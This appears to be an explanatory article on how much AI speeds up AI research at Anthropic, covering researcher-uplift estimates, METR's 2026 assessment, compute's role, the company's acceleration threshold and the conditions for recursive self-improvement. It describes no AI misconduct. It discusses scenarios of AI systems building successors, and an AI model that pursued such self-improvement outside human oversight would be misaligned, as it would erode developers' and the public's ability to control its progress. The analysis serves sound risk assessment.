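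The result depends much more on $w$. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa says he is very uncertain about this share.

AI probably also speeds up writing unimportant code more than writing code where mistakes matter more. To allow for this, Kwa assumes that if AI let researchers write unimportant code eight times as fast, it would let them write important code only twice as fast. The uplift then falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, depending on how much of researchers' coding time used to go to unimportant code.

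### Why Kwa's colleagues disagree

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial with open-source developers, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing 8 by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code, and an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

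Researchers also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws how a project's tasks depend on each other and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis as a sanity check. The economist Tom Cunningham calls these "Cadillac tasks". Such a task might go 20 times as fast with an agent as by hand and still add little to the research. Coding with agents can also be fun, so people may spend more time on it than the results justify.

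Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first trial, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same result and half of the code has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times. The simple formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6 times.

Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. His calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute by removing the useless lines from samples of human-written and AI-written code and comparing what is left.

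### What researchers say about their own uplift

Surveys of researchers give an even wider range of answers. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Kwa cites a METR survey in which a wide range of engineers and researchers reported an average uplift of around 2. Anthropic's staff gave a median of 4 in March. The Indian Express reports that by October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

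Those last two figures come from informal polls on the company's Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats them as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's gain. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so a poll can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. Still, self-reports that triple in seven months probably reflect some real improvement.

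### From researcher uplift to AI progress

Ryan Greenblatt examined what would follow if Anthropic's fourfold figure were correct, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He reasons that if researchers worked four times as fast and also had four times as much computing power for experiments, research would go four times as fast. If only the researchers speed up, more of their ideas have to wait for chips. His best guess for the speed of research, $R$, is

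$$R = U^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where $U$ is researcher uplift and $C$ is the change in computing power for experiments. With $C$ at 1, a fourfold uplift makes research about 2.15 times as fast.

But research on better methods accounts for only about two thirds of AI progress, in Greenblatt's view. The other third comes from using more computing power for training runs, which faster researchers don't change. The AI progress speed-up is therefore

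$$\tfrac{2}{3}R + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

which comes to about 1.75. To double the rate of progress, researchers would need an uplift of about 5.3.

Combining Greenblatt's formulas with Kwa's simplest estimate shows how an eightfold increase in code shrinks on the way to AI progress:

| Quantity | Factor |
|---|---|
| Code written | 8 |
| Researcher uplift | 2.8 |
| Speed of research on better methods | 1.8 |
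| AI progress speed-up | 1.5 |

Kwa uses the same exponents but stops at the third row, so he expects that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the pace. Greenblatt's figure for the same doubling is 5.3.

Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents, and considers it somewhat plausible that the exponent on labor is as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3. A fourfold uplift would then make AI progress 2.1 or 1.3 times as fast.

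He also doubted that the uplift was fourfold. His own low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview was 1.55x, which implies that AI progress speeds up by a factor of less than 1.2. If he believed the fourfold figure, he would expect an automated coder in about 1.3 years instead of four, mainly because it would mean that models were already much more capable than he had thought.

### How far can researchers make up for missing chips?

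Anthropic was much less concerned about its own fourfold figure. In the Mythos Preview system card, it estimated that doubling its overall progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Greenblatt is very skeptical of this estimate and believes the AI Futures Project's model would require only about an eightfold uplift.

One possible reason for the disagreement is how well faster researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of 1 between the two. The general version is

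$$R = \left[0.55\,U^{\rho} + 0.45\,C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is now the elasticity between researchers' labor and computing power. The table gives the resulting AI progress speed-up if computing power for experiments doesn't change.

| Elasticity | Uplift of 4 | Uplift of 40 | Unlimited uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
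| 1 | 1.8 | 5.4 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.9 | 11 | No limit |

The elasticity makes a moderate difference at an uplift of 4, but at 40 it determines whether AI progress becomes a little faster or many times faster. With an elasticity of about 0.55, a fortyfold uplift would double the pace of AI progress, as Anthropic claimed. But Anthropic hasn't published its reasoning, and Greenblatt suggests another explanation. The survey may have measured staff's general impressions rather than precise uplift, so an answer of "40" might correspond to a much smaller real uplift.

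The elasticity is plausibly fairly high, because researchers with more time can test ideas on smaller models, stop hopeless runs early and find bugs before an experiment wastes a week of computing. But these savings must eventually run out, since the value of some ideas only becomes clear in large runs. The elasticity might therefore be close to 1 for a modest uplift and much lower for a huge one. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

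### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Kwa and Greenblatt started from what researchers do and predicted the effect on progress. METR instead measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, then estimated how much of the increase AI had caused. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. They also had access to test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, and internal surveys, as Zvi describes. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at two and a half full-time employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models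 for free for the work.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher than the earlier 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased internal models. Zvi thinks these models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks one could argue for that view from the public models alone.

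However, the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the older models were underrated, some of the apparent acceleration is scores rising to match the models' actual ability.

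The index also consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers, on which models have improved most, so its growth could exaggerate progress on research judgment and other work that is hard to score. But METR saw evidence that the index sometimes understated the growth in models' practical effects, and that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. Given all this, METR settled on about 2 for well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

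### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that the computing power used for training hadn't started to grow faster. As Rodriguez summarizes the argument in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the acceleration in late 2025 but can't explain why it has lasted. Staff told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them, not by contributing research on its own.

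The interviews and surveys fit a doubling of the pace, but they aren't an independent measurement of it. METR attributes the rest to AI after ruling out other causes, which works only if it considered every important cause. METR calls the 80% very uncertain.

Its figures imply a large researcher uplift. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, the AI progress speed-up is 1.72. In Greenblatt's formula, with no extra computing power for experiments, that requires an uplift of about 3.8. This is well above his guess of 1.55 in the spring and Kwa's 2.5 in July, but the models improved enough between the estimates that all three could have been right when they were made. The twelvefold uplift from the Slack polls would make AI progress almost three times as fast, at the top of METR's range.

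METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would block further progress in the next 12 months. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, so it isn't confident in this conclusion. Readers can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

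Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. That concern is reasonable, but Anthropic had the most to gain from secrecy and also decided what outsiders could see.

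### The case for computing power

METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training the final models. Companies also use a lot of computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this may have been overlooked. If AI lets researchers test many more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips for those tests.

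If AI doubles what researchers get done and Anthropic responds by doubling the computing power for their experiments, research goes twice as fast under Greenblatt's formula. Labor accounts for 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms) and computing power for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same way attributes 44 percentage points to AI and 36 to the extra computing power. To explain METR's result, AI would then need to multiply researchers' output by about 2.1 rather than 3.8.

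Some evidence fits this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, quotes an Anthropic researcher who felt limited only by ideas and computing power, no longer by code. But the calculation assumes that each additional chip costs Anthropic about the same. Anthropic may have to take chips for experiments from training or from serving customers, and each chip it moves would then be harder to spare than the last. If Anthropic added less computing power as a result, AI deserves more of the credit. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra chip rose about 2.5-fold each time the number of chips used doubled.

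METR and Tadepalli may also just be counting differently. If Anthropic would never have bought the extra chips without AI, METR could reasonably credit AI with everything those chips made possible. Tadepalli's division is more useful for forecasting, because agents can write more code almost immediately, but someone has to make and pay for more chips. The division also matters for regulation, because if experiments depend this much on computing power, limits on it would slow progress more than you would expect from METR's 80%.

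Kwa estimates that computing power is also growing, by a factor of three a year. With an exponent of 0.45, that growth alone would multiply research effort by about 1.6 a year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift rose to 3.5, research effort would be about five times as large. Progress wouldn't necessarily be five times as fast, because ideas get harder to find, but a shortage of chips doesn't look like an immediate limit.

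### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research. In a stock-market filing that became public shortly before METR's report, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

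In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

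The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. If Tadepalli is right about computing power, it is also unclear whether the threshold's second condition holds. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the weeks after METR's. By 24 November, TechCrunch had run the headline that Anthropic "warns that it's very close to RSI capability", as listed in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which then build even better ones.

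### When acceleration keeps itself going

The pace of AI progress could double without continuing to accelerate. Better AI makes researchers more productive, but further improvements get harder to find as the easiest ones are used up. Progress keeps accelerating only if the first effect is stronger.

Suppose that every time AI software becomes twice as good, the next doubling takes $d$ times as much research effort. Meanwhile, researcher uplift rises by a factor $u$ and computing power for experiments by a factor $k$. With Greenblatt's exponents, each doubling takes less time than the last if

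$$u^{0.55}\,k^{0.45} > d$$

If the two sides are equal, progress continues at a steady pace. If the left side is smaller, progress slows even though AI keeps getting better at research. In the growth model from economics, $d$ is $2^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

For example, let $d$ be 1.5, let computing power stay fixed, and let the first doubling take 12 months.

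| Uplift multiplies with each doubling by | Each doubling takes | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 50% longer | 158 months |
| 1.8 | 9% longer | 71 months |
| 2.1 | About the same time | 60 months |
| 2.5 | 9% less time | 50 months |
| 4 | 30% less time | 33 months |

In the second row, further growth in uplift cuts the time for five doublings by more than half, but progress still slows down. More computing power would make acceleration easier to sustain. If computing power grew by a factor of 1.5 with each doubling, uplift would only have to grow by more than a factor of 1.5 as well. But the company would have to keep adding chips, so software alone wouldn't be driving the acceleration.

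The value of $d$ is invented, and the real value matters a great deal. If improving AI software got harder as quickly as improving technology does in the economy as a whole, with $\beta$ at 3.1, $d$ would be almost 9, and uplift would have to grow almost fiftyfold with each doubling. Software may be much easier to improve than that, and METR saw no strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. But we can't tell from one year of faster progress which side of the condition is larger, because a single large rise in uplift would produce the same initial acceleration as a self-sustaining loop.

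The boldest forecasts therefore deserve caution. Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, and Zvi thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a similarly naive reading. Both acknowledge that condition. To test whether the acceleration compounds, METR would need to repeat the investigation and check whether the pace had increased again after accounting for experiment compute.

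### Progress sped up before agents worked alone

Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while its agents were still mostly assistants. Anyone who forecast no effect until agents could run whole projects would have missed this first doubling. If other AI companies are similar, AI research can accelerate before agents have month-long or year-long task horizons. At OpenAI, the success rates from October imply a 50% horizon of only a few hours on real research tasks.

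Assistance from agents can start the acceleration, but longer horizons matter more for sustaining it. With an uplift of 4, a result that used to take a researcher 40 hours takes her 10. If uplift has to grow 2.1-fold with each doubling to keep the pace steady, as in the example above, it must reach about 37 after three more doublings. The same result would then have to take her only about an hour, including the time she spends choosing the question, briefing the agents and checking what they found. She can't direct 40 hours' worth of work step by step in an hour, so agents would have to do most of it unattended. More or faster chips could reduce the uplift required, but without them the acceleration would continue only if agents became much more autonomous.
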